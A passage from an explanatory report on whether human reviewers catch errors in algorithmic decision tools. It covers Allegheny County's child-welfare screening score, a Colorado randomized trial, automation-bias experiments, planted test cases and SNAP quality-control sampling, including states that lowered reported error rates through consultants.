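Staff investigated families who should have had a mandatory flag at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low. Taken literally, this result means that the score made no difference in these cases. But the investigation rate for families above the cut-off rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards, which suggests that the score or the flag did matter. The fault may have lowered scores most for families with long records, whom screeners would have investigated anyway.

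Like the Dane County bail trial, this study cannot show whether screeners noticed that the advice was bad or simply reached a different view. The result for the child is the same either way, but the difference affects what an agency should protect. If screeners caught errors because they judged each case independently, they need time and access to the original records more than training in how to spot a faulty score.

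### Differences between screeners, and between Black and white children

Many of these screeners had learned the job before the tool existed, so newer staff might have been worse at compensating for the fault. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this with 76 screeners:

- 11 senior screeners, who had handled at least 300 reports before the tool arrived and 300 after
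- 16 junior screeners, who started later and had also handled at least 300
- 49 others, mostly temporary staff.

All three groups of screeners compensated about equally for underestimated scores. Among cases with no mandatory flag, the same displayed score and similar recorded details, an underestimated score raised the chance of an investigation by 14 percentage points for senior screeners, 15 for junior screeners and 14 for the rest. Screeners evidently did not need experience without the tool to do this, although the junior screeners worked alongside senior colleagues and may have learned from them.

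The groups did differ in other ways. Junior screeners followed the displayed score slightly more closely, with each extra point raising the chance of an investigation by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for senior screeners. Senior screeners also investigated more often, by roughly 6 percentage points at a displayed score of 13 (about average), after adjusting for the recorded details. Supervisors said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, which could explain part of this gap. The study does not show which group made better decisions.

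Cheng and Chouldechova also found that screeners were 3.5 percentage points more likely to investigate reports about Black children than reports about white children with the same displayed score. Once they accounted for whether each score was too high, too low or correct, the gap shrank to 0.2 points. The fault had overestimated risk more often for white children, so white children tended to have lower true scores than Black children with the same displayed score.

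In the 11 months after the county fixed the fault, the gap at a given score was still 5.5 points, so the fault did not fully explain it. The gap fell to 0.7 points, which could be chance, after the researchers adjusted for the month, the supervisor and details such as the type of allegation. But such adjustments can hide unfairness. If teachers or doctors report Black families more readily, the recorded allegations already reflect that. An agency that compares override rates by race should therefore check whether the scores are equally accurate for each group and where the underlying records come from.

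The Allegheny County Department of Human Services also cites a study that compared decisions before and after the tool, using reports the tool did not affect as a benchmark. Among the highest-risk reports, the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. The drop is encouraging, though the county changed other policies at the same time.

### The Allegheny tool in 2025 and 2026

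Allegheny County still uses the tool, which its Department of Human Services describes on the *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page as supporting professional judgement rather than replacing it. The main legal dispute involves Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who both have disabilities and whose baby went into foster care. They sued the county and six of its staff in 2024. A federal judge let the case proceed on 31 March 2026, according to WPXI's *Federal judge clears family’s federal lawsuit against Allegheny County CYF*.

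The lawsuit names people as defendants, not the software. But NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that opposes needless removals of children, reports that, according to the family's lawyers, a caseworker told the couple the "machine" had labelled them high-risk. This conflicts with the county's statement that investigators and caseworkers never see the score. If the lawyers are right, a score meant only for the hotline decision influenced a later and much more serious decision, or was at least used to justify it.

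The Associated Press reported earlier that the US Justice Department was investigating whether the tool discriminated against people with disabilities. Project Milk Carton's *The Number That Knocks* (2026), a campaigning newsletter, says the inquiry had produced no public findings by July 2026. An article published by the Pulitzer Center explains that families are not allowed to see their scores, so they cannot point out a wrong one. During the fault, only staff could catch an error, and they did not know there was one.

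### A trial with 4,681 children

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. The paper does not name the county, but Allegheny's review of the research identifies it as Larimer County. The figures below come from the February 2026 version of the paper.

In this county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning. They read each allegation aloud, look up the family's records and discuss the case until they agree. They investigate about 30% of reports. The tool again gives a score from 1 to 20. The lowest score corresponds to a less than 0.5% chance of foster care within two years, and the highest to a 48% chance. The tool relies mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and does not use the new allegation.

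The software randomly assigned each household to one of two groups the first time it appeared. The team could see the scores for only one of the groups. Households stayed in the same group if someone reported them again, which is important because many families are reported repeatedly. According to Grimon and Mills, a trial elsewhere randomized by team and day instead, so families with repeated reports became more likely to end up with a score.

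Teams did not have to look at the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the decisions for which it was available. That figure measures how often teams used the score, not how often they agreed with it. The tool did not recommend investigating or closing cases, so the trial has no override rate.

Grimon and Mills measured outcomes using hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated. This avoids the gap in the records that complicates research on bail. They combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect into a "harm index". The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect.

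| Outcome | Without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.05 | 0.046 |
| *Visits per 100 children:* | | | |
| High-priority admissions | 54.3 | −6.9 | 0.112 |
| Injuries | 16.6 | −3.4 | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 13.7 | −1.6 | 0.335 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 7.9 | −3.4 | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.142 |
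| Confirmed maltreatment | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.585 |

Injury admissions fell by 21%, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. An earlier draft by Grimon and Mills (January 2025) put the fall at 29%. All six measures improved. The researchers had chosen the measures in advance but not the method for combining them, although other reasonable methods gave similar results.

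The strongest statistical result was a fall in the share of children in the worst 1% of the harm index, from about 1.5% to 0.6%. The researchers did not plan that test beforehand, so it deserves less weight than its p-value of 0.004 suggests. They detected no change in repeat reports or removals, though the trial was too small to rule out even a fairly large effect on removals. The tool probably reduced harm, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

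The results on disparities are weaker. The estimated gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income narrowed by 50% to 80%, but none of these changes is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which the researchers later traced to an error in how they used statistical software.

Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores, but with it the rates were comparable. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

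### How staff did better without following the score

Teams with the tool chose different families to investigate, but they did not investigate more families overall or investigate high-scoring families more often. Among children whose cases the teams closed, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had the tool. Because the two groups of families were alike at the start, this suggests that the teams became better at recognising which cases they could safely close. Investigators also found injuries on 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%.

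Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, which left them more attention for the new allegation. The teams' notes fit this explanation. When teams had the tool, their notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words such as "new" or "prior". The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, including those where the team had recorded some uncertainty.

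A high score also doesn't mean that another investigation will help. Nearly a third of the children with the highest score had already been investigated in the previous year. Suppose a family scores 20 because of old reports, and an investigator visited last month. A second visit may achieve little. Another family scores 8, but a violent new partner has just moved in, which the tool has no way to detect. A sensible team might visit the second family first. Caseworkers in Sweden's employment offices faced a similar choice between helping the people at highest risk and helping those who would gain most.

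The explanation remains tentative, because the score might have reminded teams to think about family history regardless of the number. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found some evidence that the number itself has a limited role. In transcripts of their discussions, caseworkers ignored middling scores, noticed extreme ones and rarely changed a decision to match the score.

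The Colorado results also raise doubts about rules like Allegheny's high-risk default. Among children with a score of 20 whose cases the teams closed, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool but only 0.1 with it. Teams that could see the score seem to have found most of the children whom a compulsory investigation would have protected. Grimon and Mills therefore expect little extra benefit from such a rule, although this comparison rests on few children. They also estimate that following the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, this would not have reduced harm more than the teams did with the tool, though the difference in harm was small enough to be chance.

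### What a fault and a trial can each test

A software fault lets researchers estimate a catch rate, because they know which outputs were wrong. However, the cases it affects are not a random sample. Allegheny's fault affected families with particular records and affected Black and white children differently, so some of what looks like good judgement may reflect which cases the fault changed. The Allegheny studies also have no independent measure of harm to the children, such as hospital records.

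By contrast, a randomised trial can show whether giving staff a score leaves children better off, but not whether any particular disagreement with the score was right. The Colorado teams may have ignored some scores they should have followed and still done better on average.

An agency can study a fault with little effort if it has kept each displayed score and can recalculate it from corrected data. By then the fault has already harmed families, some through an unnecessary investigation and others through a missed one. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that displaying wrong scores for real children as an experiment would be unethical. Deliberate errors therefore belong in practice cases. But an agency that discovers a fault has good reason to study it as well as fix it, and Allegheny deserves credit for giving researchers the data. It could have found the problem sooner by recalculating a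 random sample of scores every month.

Withholding a tool from some families is easier to defend while the tool is unproven. In the Colorado trial, nobody knew beforehand whether the score would help or harm, and the teams kept all their usual information and full control over every decision. This defense weakens as evidence of a benefit builds up, so an agency should decide in advance when it will stop the trial. The Colorado county made the tool available for all families when its trial ended.

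The tool cost about $280,000 over two years and $15,000 a year after that. Grimon and Mills estimate that it saved the public $1.25 million, but this assumes 20 fewer maltreated children, a number taken from the unplanned test of the worst 1%. The larger obstacle for most agencies is having too few cases for a trial. This trial covered 4,681 children over seventeen months, and its main result was only just below the usual threshold for significance, so smaller counties would have to run a trial together.

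Neither study tests whether requiring a supervisor's approval for an override helps. Allegheny could test this by applying the high-risk default to a random half of discretionary reports that score 18 and showing screeners the plain score for the rest. Staff could still investigate any family in either group. Hospital records could show whether the default protected more children or only led to more investigations.

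## Do reviewers notice wrong advice? Experiments and planted test cases

Allegheny County's catch rate is known only because its software showed wrong scores for real families. An experiment can give people invented cases with wrong advice and measure the same thing without harming anyone. An agency can also slip such cases into its reviewers' ordinary work.

### Dutch civil servants and a teacher's score

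Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, asked people to imagine sitting on the board of a Dutch high school. The school had three teachers on trial contracts and could keep two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which source to believe.

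The researchers told a random half of the participants that an algorithm had produced the score and the rest that consultants had. If people are biased towards automation, more of them should dismiss the low-scoring teacher when told that the score came from an algorithm.

| Participants | Date | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public | February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
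| 904 members of the public | March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The small differences in the first two experiments could easily be due to chance. The civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than the consultants. In every group, more than three-quarters of participants ignored the score and dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

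The second experiment also tested whether people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. The low-scoring teacher had either a typical Dutch surname or one common among Moroccan-Dutch people. Participants of Dutch descent dismissed her in 12.3% of cases when the name was Moroccan and 8.6% when it was Dutch, but the evidence for this gap is borderline (p = 0.04 on a one-sided test, 0.08 on a two-sided one). There was no clear sign that the source of the score mattered. Among the civil servants, the dismissal rate was lower when the name was Moroccan (5.0%) than when it was Dutch (8.3%).

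The childcare benefits scandal may explain the civil servants' answers. The Dutch tax authority had used an algorithm, with nationality among its inputs, to select benefit applications for staff to check. Officials wrongly accused thousands of families, many of foreign descent, of fraud and made some repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the civil servants took the survey the next month. A third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that could be due to chance.

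Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. But a panel with links to the government had invited the officials, so some may have given the answer they thought they should. Nobody ran the experiment on civil servants before the scandal, which makes it hard to tell these explanations apart.

The experiments are also weaker evidence about catching errors than they appear. Participants read that the score was 95% accurate, and no one had established which teacher the school should have let go, so the results show which of two conflicting sources people believe. The conflicting evidence also appeared beside the score, whereas a caseworker often has to look for it. Each participant made only one decision, with no time to get used to the software. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his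 own research that people who had come to rely on a system became worse at noticing even its obvious errors.

### Professionals with a discriminatory adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct advice that they knew might be discriminatory (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 "applicants" in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game that measured how much of a loan they would pay back. They then trained software to predict the results from personal characteristics. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and a "fair" version left them out.

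In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each compared 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from every pair. Of these, 460 had no software, 474 had the fair version and 477 had the generic version, which strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The instructions warned that relying on the generic version could lead to discrimination. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose had done well.

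Participants followed the fair and generic versions of the software equally often, and neither very much. Even when the software rated one applicant two grades higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Without software, they favoured women and Germans. The fair version removed the gender gap but not the preference for Germans. With the generic version, participants discriminated against women and Italians.

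So people who rejected nearly half of the software's advice still adopted its bias. Frequent overrides offer little protection against discrimination if they are unrelated to the discriminatory part of the advice.

A recommendation can be a good prediction and still be wrong because it rests on a characteristic that the law forbids an official to consider. In the experiment, the generic version predicted slightly better than the other in the researchers' own check (92% accuracy against 85% for lending), although they did not test it on separate data. Most participants would have earned more by following either version than they did by choosing for themselves. An agency has to decide which kind of error it wants reviewers to catch, and tell them. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and said they would put their employer's interests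 before their own view of fairness.

### Benefits caseworkers and a chatbot

A more recent experiment, reported in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), did use questions with known answers. The participants were 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food assistance but do not decide the applications. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's rules. A control group of 31 had no help, while the other 94 saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot whose accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%. The researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance, so the results do not depend on how good any particular language model is.

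The table shows the share of correct answers on the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

| Difficulty | No suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 30% | 85% |
| Medium | 54% | 22% | 79% |
| Hard | 22% | 13% | 68% |

On easy questions, a wrong suggestion misled most of the caseworkers who would have been right on their own. There were only four easy questions, so the exact figures are uncertain. Caseworkers also rejected good advice, with a false override rate of 15% on easy questions and 32% on hard ones. Their impressions of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04).

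Chatbot suggestions still helped overall. Average accuracy was 49% without them and 70% with them, and even the worst chatbots raised it by 8 percentage points. But the questions were deliberately difficult, and bad advice could lower accuracy much more for an expert who would have got 90% right alone.

These caseworkers did much worse at resisting wrong advice than the Dutch participants, probably because nothing on the screen contradicted it. They had to know the rule already, and the researchers had asked them not to look anything up. Showing the relevant rule or document next to the system output would therefore help, as would making corrections easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

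Training may also help people reject wrong AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy at West Point had about 60% lower odds than the general public of following wrong advice on easy identification tasks. Experiments on laypeople may therefore overstate how often trained officials make this mistake, although military identification is very different from benefits work.

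*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), the best recent trial with government officials, did not plant errors. Eight adjudicators in Colorado drafted follow-up questions for old unemployment claims, with a language model in some weeks and without it in others. All eight called the tool useful, but quality reviewers who did not know how each draft was written found no clear improvement. The average saving of four seconds per claim could be due to chance. The model was small and is now dated, so a newer one might do better, but asking staff whether they like a tool would still be a poor substitute for testing them with it.

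### False bombs on airport screens

Airports have tested reviewers on the job for years. Security screeners check X-ray images of bags for bombs, guns and knives, which almost never appear. Many airports use threat image projection, software that occasionally adds a prerecorded image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The software records whether the screener spots the weapon and immediately tells them the result.

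Projecting images of threats into X-ray scans of baggage gives screeners practice at finding threats they would otherwise see too rarely to learn from, and lets the airport measure how many they catch. Screeners at one large European airport missed about 12% of projected threats (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*).

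Their own study examined whether the images look real enough. About one in six had a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. The researchers showed 600 of the airport's images to 83 professional screeners. The screeners spotted threats more easily when they lay at odd angles, but not when they seemed to pass through other objects. The researchers estimate that the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7% without the odd angles.

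That is a small distortion, so the system seems to work reasonably well as a measurement. It is harder to establish whether it makes screeners better at finding real bombs. Earlier research suggests that people miss targets more often when they are rare and that feedback helps, but this study did not compare airports with and without projected threats.

### Planting test cases in an office

A planted test case is a case with a known right answer and a deliberately wrong system output. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, lists a version of this, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, among the ways to check that human review is meaningful.

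The best errors to plant are ones the software has already made, which an agency can find in appeals, complaints and quality checks. Gosciak and colleagues based their questions on common errors in food assistance and had two experts confirm each answer. An agency can take closed files, change the personal details and ask two experienced officials to decide each case separately, without seeing the system's output. It should keep only the cases on which they agree. If the decision is discretionary, the planted error should be one that any official would have to correct, such as a score based on somebody else's criminal record.

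The file must contain what a careful reviewer would need to spot the error. If the software has left a child out of a household, the child's birth certificate should be in the file. Some errors should be too harsh and others too lenient, because reviewers may be better at catching one kind. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) varied the direction of the error in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, in which they gave education experts student work with wrong marks. The agency should also plant cases with correct outputs. Otherwise, a reviewer who recognises a test will know to override.

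Test cases have to arrive in the same way as real ones, with the usual forms, scanned letters and missing information. A file of three tidy documents would stand out. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) explains that staff at the Houston Forensic Science Center studied how each section normally received its work before the center began sending its analysts made-up evidence. If benefits reviewers normally look people up in another database, the invented claimant has to be there too.

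The agency must also prevent test cases from affecting real people. Each one needs a hidden marker that stops the system from issuing a payment, letter or referral, and a named official outside the team should check daily that the system has issued none. The agency should also exclude test cases from published statistics and from any data used to retrain the software.

An office could copy the airports more closely by changing the output on a real claimant's file and revealing the change as soon as the reviewer submits a decision. This would be fully realistic, but if the reveal failed, a real person could lose a benefit. Invented cases are safer, but they still take time away from real applicants. At half an hour each, 80 test cases take 40 hours. For bail hearings or child-protection hotlines, where waiting can be dangerous, it is better to use invented cases in practice sessions.

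Staff should know that tests happen, what they are for and who sees the results, but not which cases are tests. If reviewers discovered a secret programme, they would have good reason to distrust it. Reviewers should also get feedback soon after each test, as screeners do.

The agency should count an error as caught only if the reviewer changed the result or sent the case back because of that error. It should separately record cases where the reviewer noticed the error but chose another wrong result. It can also check whether the correction reached the point where the marker stops the test case.

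### What 28 out of 40 shows

Suppose an agency plants 40 wrong outputs and reviewers catch 28. The catch rate is 28 ÷ 40 = 70%. Another 40 cases would probably give a slightly different figure, so the agency needs a range as well. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, is:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.7), n is the number of planted errors (40) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is 0.68 ± 0.14, or roughly 55% to 82%. If the agency repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

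The agency can fairly conclude that its reviewers catch more than half of errors like these, but probably fewer than nine in ten. It cannot tell whether they meet a 75% target. With 160 planted errors and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 62% to 77%.

The formula also assumes that the results are independent. If four reviewers handle ten cases each, one careless reviewer could change the total considerably, so it is better to spread the cases among many reviewers.

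Small samples make it hard to detect improvement. If reviewers caught 34 of another 40 errors after a training course, the catch rate would have risen from 70% to 85%, but the true change could be anything from a fall of about 3 percentage points to a rise of about 32. Results for individuals are even less certain. For someone who caught two errors out of four, the interval is 15% to 85%, which is too wide to justify disciplining or promoting them. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* similarly recommends pooling airport results until there are enough to analyse.

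Reviewers who catch 70% of the software's errors can still make decisions worse overall by overriding correct outputs. Suppose the software is wrong in 500 of 10,000 grant-or-refuse cases. Reviewers would correct about 350 of those errors, but if they also overrode more than 350 of the 9,500 correct outputs, or 3.7%, they would introduce more errors than they fixed. A test with 40 planted correct outputs would be too small to rule this out, because even if reviewers left all 40 alone, the true rate of false overrides could be as high as 9%. The agency would need about 100 correct outputs, with no false overrides, to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 3.7%.

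### Reviewers on their best behaviour, and errors that are too easy

People often work more carefully when they know someone is watching. In the Colorado trial, quality reviewers compared questions that adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial with questions the agency had actually sent on the same claims. They preferred the trial questions 56% of the time and the agency's questions 26% of the time. Magesh and colleagues suggest that being in a trial may have made the adjudicators more careful, though these adjudicators may also have been more skilled than average, and they had no backlog to clear.

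Planted cases reduce this problem because reviewers do not know which cases are tests. They don't remove it, since reviewers know that any case could be one. If that makes reviewers more careful with every case, applicants benefit, but the measured catch rate then applies only while the tests continue. An agency could check for this by comparing the time reviewers spend on real cases before and after the programme starts. It should also keep test cases rare. If one case in five contains a planted error, reviewers will expect errors and look harder than they would in ordinary work.

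Afterwards, the agency can ask reviewers which cases they thought were tests. If they caught 90% of the errors in the cases they suspected and 50% in the others, the 50% figure is probably closer to their everyday performance.

Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that scholars have criticised ordinary proficiency tests for forensic analysts as too easy. Test designers can only plant errors they have thought of, and the errors an agency already knows about are those that somebody was able to notice.

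It helps to report easy and hard errors separately. Suppose 30 of the 40 planted errors were easy, and reviewers caught 26 of those (87%) but only two of the ten hard ones (20%). The overall catch rate is still 70%. If real errors are half easy and half hard, however, the rate in practice would be nearer 53% (0.5 × 87% + 0.5 × 20%). To find out the real mix, the agency has to recheck a random sample of real decisions.

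## US food assistance: drawing a sample of decisions and estimating the error rate

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food, was rechecking random samples of its decisions long before it used AI.

SNAP served more than 37 million people in March 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026). States decide who qualifies and how much each household gets. The Food and Nutrition Service, part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), supervises them. Its quality control system compares the benefit a household received with the one it should have received, so the method works whether a caseworker or a computer made the mistake.

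### How states choose the cases

Under *§ 275.10 Scope and purpose* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, each state draws one sample of households that receive benefits and another of households that it turned down, suspended or cut off.

The eCFR's *§ 275.11 Sampling* sets the minimum sample sizes. A state with 60,000 or more participating households must review at least 2,400 of them a year, or 1,020 if it promises not to dispute the resulting error rate on the grounds that the sample was small. The state selects about a twelfth of the sample each month.

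The Food and Nutrition Service recommends starting at a random point in a list of cases and taking every kth case from there. A state with 850,000 households that needs 85 cases a month would pick a random number from 1 to 10,000, start with the household at that position on the list, and take every 10,000th household after it.

Reviewers may not replace a selected household with another. A family that has moved twice and changed jobs is harder to review than a pensioner with a fixed income, and its benefit is more likely to be wrong. If reviewers could swap such families for pensioners, they would underestimate the error rate.

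The list of cases from which an agency draws its sample also has to be complete. If the list includes only cases that officials opened, the sample will miss everyone the software screened out earlier, like the job applicants rejected by Canada's résumé tool.

### Investigating each household again

The eCFR's *§ 275.12 Review of active cases* requires the reviewer to interview each sampled household that receives benefits, normally face to face, as well as reread its file. When the household's own documents are inadequate, the reviewer must seek confirmation from outside sources such as banks or payroll records. If the sources conflict, the reviewer has to work out which is right. The reviewer then recalculates the benefit and compares it with what the state authorised.

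This can reveal errors that a file check would miss. If a caseworker entered somebody's wages incorrectly, the calculation on file may still be consistent with the wrong wages. Officials who check the recommendations of the UK Home Office's immigration tool against faulty records can miss errors for the same reason.

Some differences do not count as errors. If a household's income rose after it was approved and the rules did not require it to report the change, the reviewer ignores the increase. Small differences do not count either. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2025) puts the threshold at $57 a month for fiscal year 2025 and $58 for 2026. Any payment to an ineligible household counts as an error, even if it is below the threshold.

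The payment error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments as a share of all benefits paid. The two do not offset each other, so if one household gets $80 too much and another gets $80 too little, the state has made $160 of errors. USDA's *SNAP Payment Error Rates* attributes most errors to unintentional mistakes by the agency or the household, so the rate is not a fraud rate.

Reviewers must also report any wrong information to the state so that it can correct the household's case, a task the next section covers.

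### Refusals and terminations

States with at least 5,000 refusals, suspensions and terminations a month must review 800 of them a year, or 680 if they make the same promise about sample size. The results go into a separate error rate, which USDA put at 44.5% nationally in fiscal year 2023. In 2016 it was 23%.

The 44.5% includes both households that were wrongly refused and cases in which the state followed the wrong procedure, acted late or sent an unclear notice. State rates vary widely. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* reports 18.4% for Idaho and 82.3% for Georgia in fiscal year 2024. An agency designing its own reviews should report wrong results and faulty procedures separately, because a family wrongly refused food assistance suffers a different harm from one that gets a confusing letter about a correct refusal.

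Wrongful refusals do not affect the payment error rate, since no benefit was paid. A state could therefore lower that rate by refusing every complicated application. An agency that checks only the payments its software approved would also miss wrongful refusals.

The sample of refusals also excludes people who withdrew their applications before the state decided. If a confusing online form makes eligible people give up, neither sample will include them.

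### The federal recheck

A state has an interest in finding few errors, so federal reviewers recheck some of its cases. Under the eCFR's *§ 275.3 Federal monitoring*, they normally select up to 400 of a state's completed benefit cases and up to 160 of its refusals and terminations. If the state disputes a federal finding, the dispute goes to an arbitrator who was not directly involved in the recheck.

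The Food and Nutrition Service then uses the benefit cases it rechecked to correct the state's whole sample. In simplified notation, the formula in the eCFR's *§ 275.23 Determination of State agency program performance* is:

corrected average = F + b × (S − s)

- F is the average overpayment that federal reviewers found in the rechecked cases.
- s is the average that the state found in the same cases.
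- S is the average that the state found in its full sample.
- b is how much the federal finding tends to rise when the state's finding is a dollar higher.

Suppose the state found an average overpayment of $10 in its full sample and $9 in the cases that federal reviewers rechecked, while the reviewers found $12 in those same cases. If b is 0.9, the corrected average is 12 + 0.9 × (10 − 9) = $12.90. With an average benefit of $200, the overpayment rate rises from the state's 5% to 6.45%. Adding the underpayment rate, calculated the same way, gives the total error rate.

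With this design, a few hundred careful rechecks can correct a much larger set of reviews, provided the second group of reviewers works independently of the first. An agency could do the same by having its regular quality staff review 1,000 AI-assisted decisions and a panel of outside specialists recheck 200 of them.

### What a high error rate costs

USDA (2026) announced in June that the national payment error rate for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* divides the rate into overpayments of 9.28% and underpayments of 1.33%.

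Until now the federal government has paid for all SNAP benefits. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025, most states with high error rates will have to pay part of the cost from October 2027. For the first year, they can choose whether their share is based on their 2025 or 2026 error rate.

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | Annual cost if the state issues $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
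| Below 6% | 0% | $0 |
| 6% to under 8% | 5% | $50 million |
| 8% to under 10% | 10% | $100 million |
| 10% or more | 15% | $150 million |

An older, much smaller penalty still exists. It applies when a state's error rate is clearly above the national average for at least two years running. The state owes 10% of the amount found by multiplying the benefits it issued by the part of its error rate above 6%. A state that issues $1 billion with an error rate of 13% would owe $7 million under this rule and $150 million under the new one.

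The older rule also allows for chance by requiring a 95% probability that the state's rate is more than 105% of the national figure. The new brackets have no such allowance, although a state can move between them by chance. Nebraska avoided payment with a rate of 5.9%. As a rough guide, if 5.9% of 1,020 sampled cases are wrong, the margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points.

The states with the highest error rates get extra time. KCUR's *States may soon owe millions of dollars for SNAP* (2026) reports that those with rates above 13.32% will not pay until fiscal year 2029 or 2030. The Cato Institute's *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, which argues for keeping the 2027 deadline for all other states, says the delay could encourage officials to keep error rates high. In early December 2026, Congress was still considering a delay for all states.

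### How states lowered their rates without fixing the errors

Much smaller sums distorted SNAP's samples when the federal government paid bonuses to states with low or improving error rates. In September 2015 the USDA Office of Inspector General reported that all eight states it reviewed had used consultants or error review committees to reduce the errors their quality control staff found.

In seven of the states, the reported error rate fell by an average of 55% from the year before the state hired a consultant to the year after. Wisconsin's fell from 7.38% to 1.11%. The consultants mostly left the original benefit decisions alone and trained the staff who checked them.

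One technique was to look for a second mistake that would offset the first. In one case, a reviewer found that a household had underreported its income and so received too much in benefits. The reviewer then helped the household identify prescription costs it had never claimed, which reduced the overpayment. Another technique was to average income over extra months if that reduced the error. In one state, a committee re-examined 53 cases with errors and reduced or removed the error in 16, which lowered the state's error rate from 3.45% to 2.91%.

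Rechecking only the apparent errors biases the estimated error rate downward. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases are wrong. Reviewers miss 20 of these errors and wrongly report errors in 20 correct cases, so they still report 100 errors, and the measured rate is the correct 10%. If a committee then re-examines only the reported errors and clears the 20 correct cases, the measured rate falls to 8%, which is too low even though every change the committee made was right.

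The federal recheck should have caught some of these problems. The inspector general found that none of the 60 rechecked cases it examined had received a full, independent federal review. Federal reviewers had relied on partial files and the state's own conclusions. In 27 of the 60 cases, the state's results were unsupported, questionable or inaccurate.

The Food and Nutrition Service objected that the auditors had sampled only 60 of 3,167 cases, less than 2%. The objection is weak because the precision of a random sample depends mainly on the number of cases in it, not on their share of the total. If the 60 cases are treated as a simple random sample, the 27 errors found put the error rate between about 33% and 58%. That range is wide, but even its low end is a high error rate.

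The agency's argument that other changes might have lowered the error rates was stronger. States may hire consultants after an unusually bad year, when some improvement would be likely anyway. But in addition to the before-and-after comparison, there are case notes showing that reviewers removed errors by methods that federal policy prohibited.

USDA's own review then found data problems in 42 of 53 state agencies, and USDA could not calculate a national error rate for fiscal year 2015.

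Several states later paid to settle claims over their use of the same consultant. Virginia agreed to pay $7.1 million and admitted that the consultant had trained its staff to "use whatever means necessary" to find a decision correct and, if they could not, to find a reason to drop the case from the sample. Wisconsin paid nearly $7 million, and the Justice Department said the state had received three years of bonuses it was not entitled to. Alaska settled similar allegations for nearly $2.5 million, and Louisiana settled for over $3.9 million.

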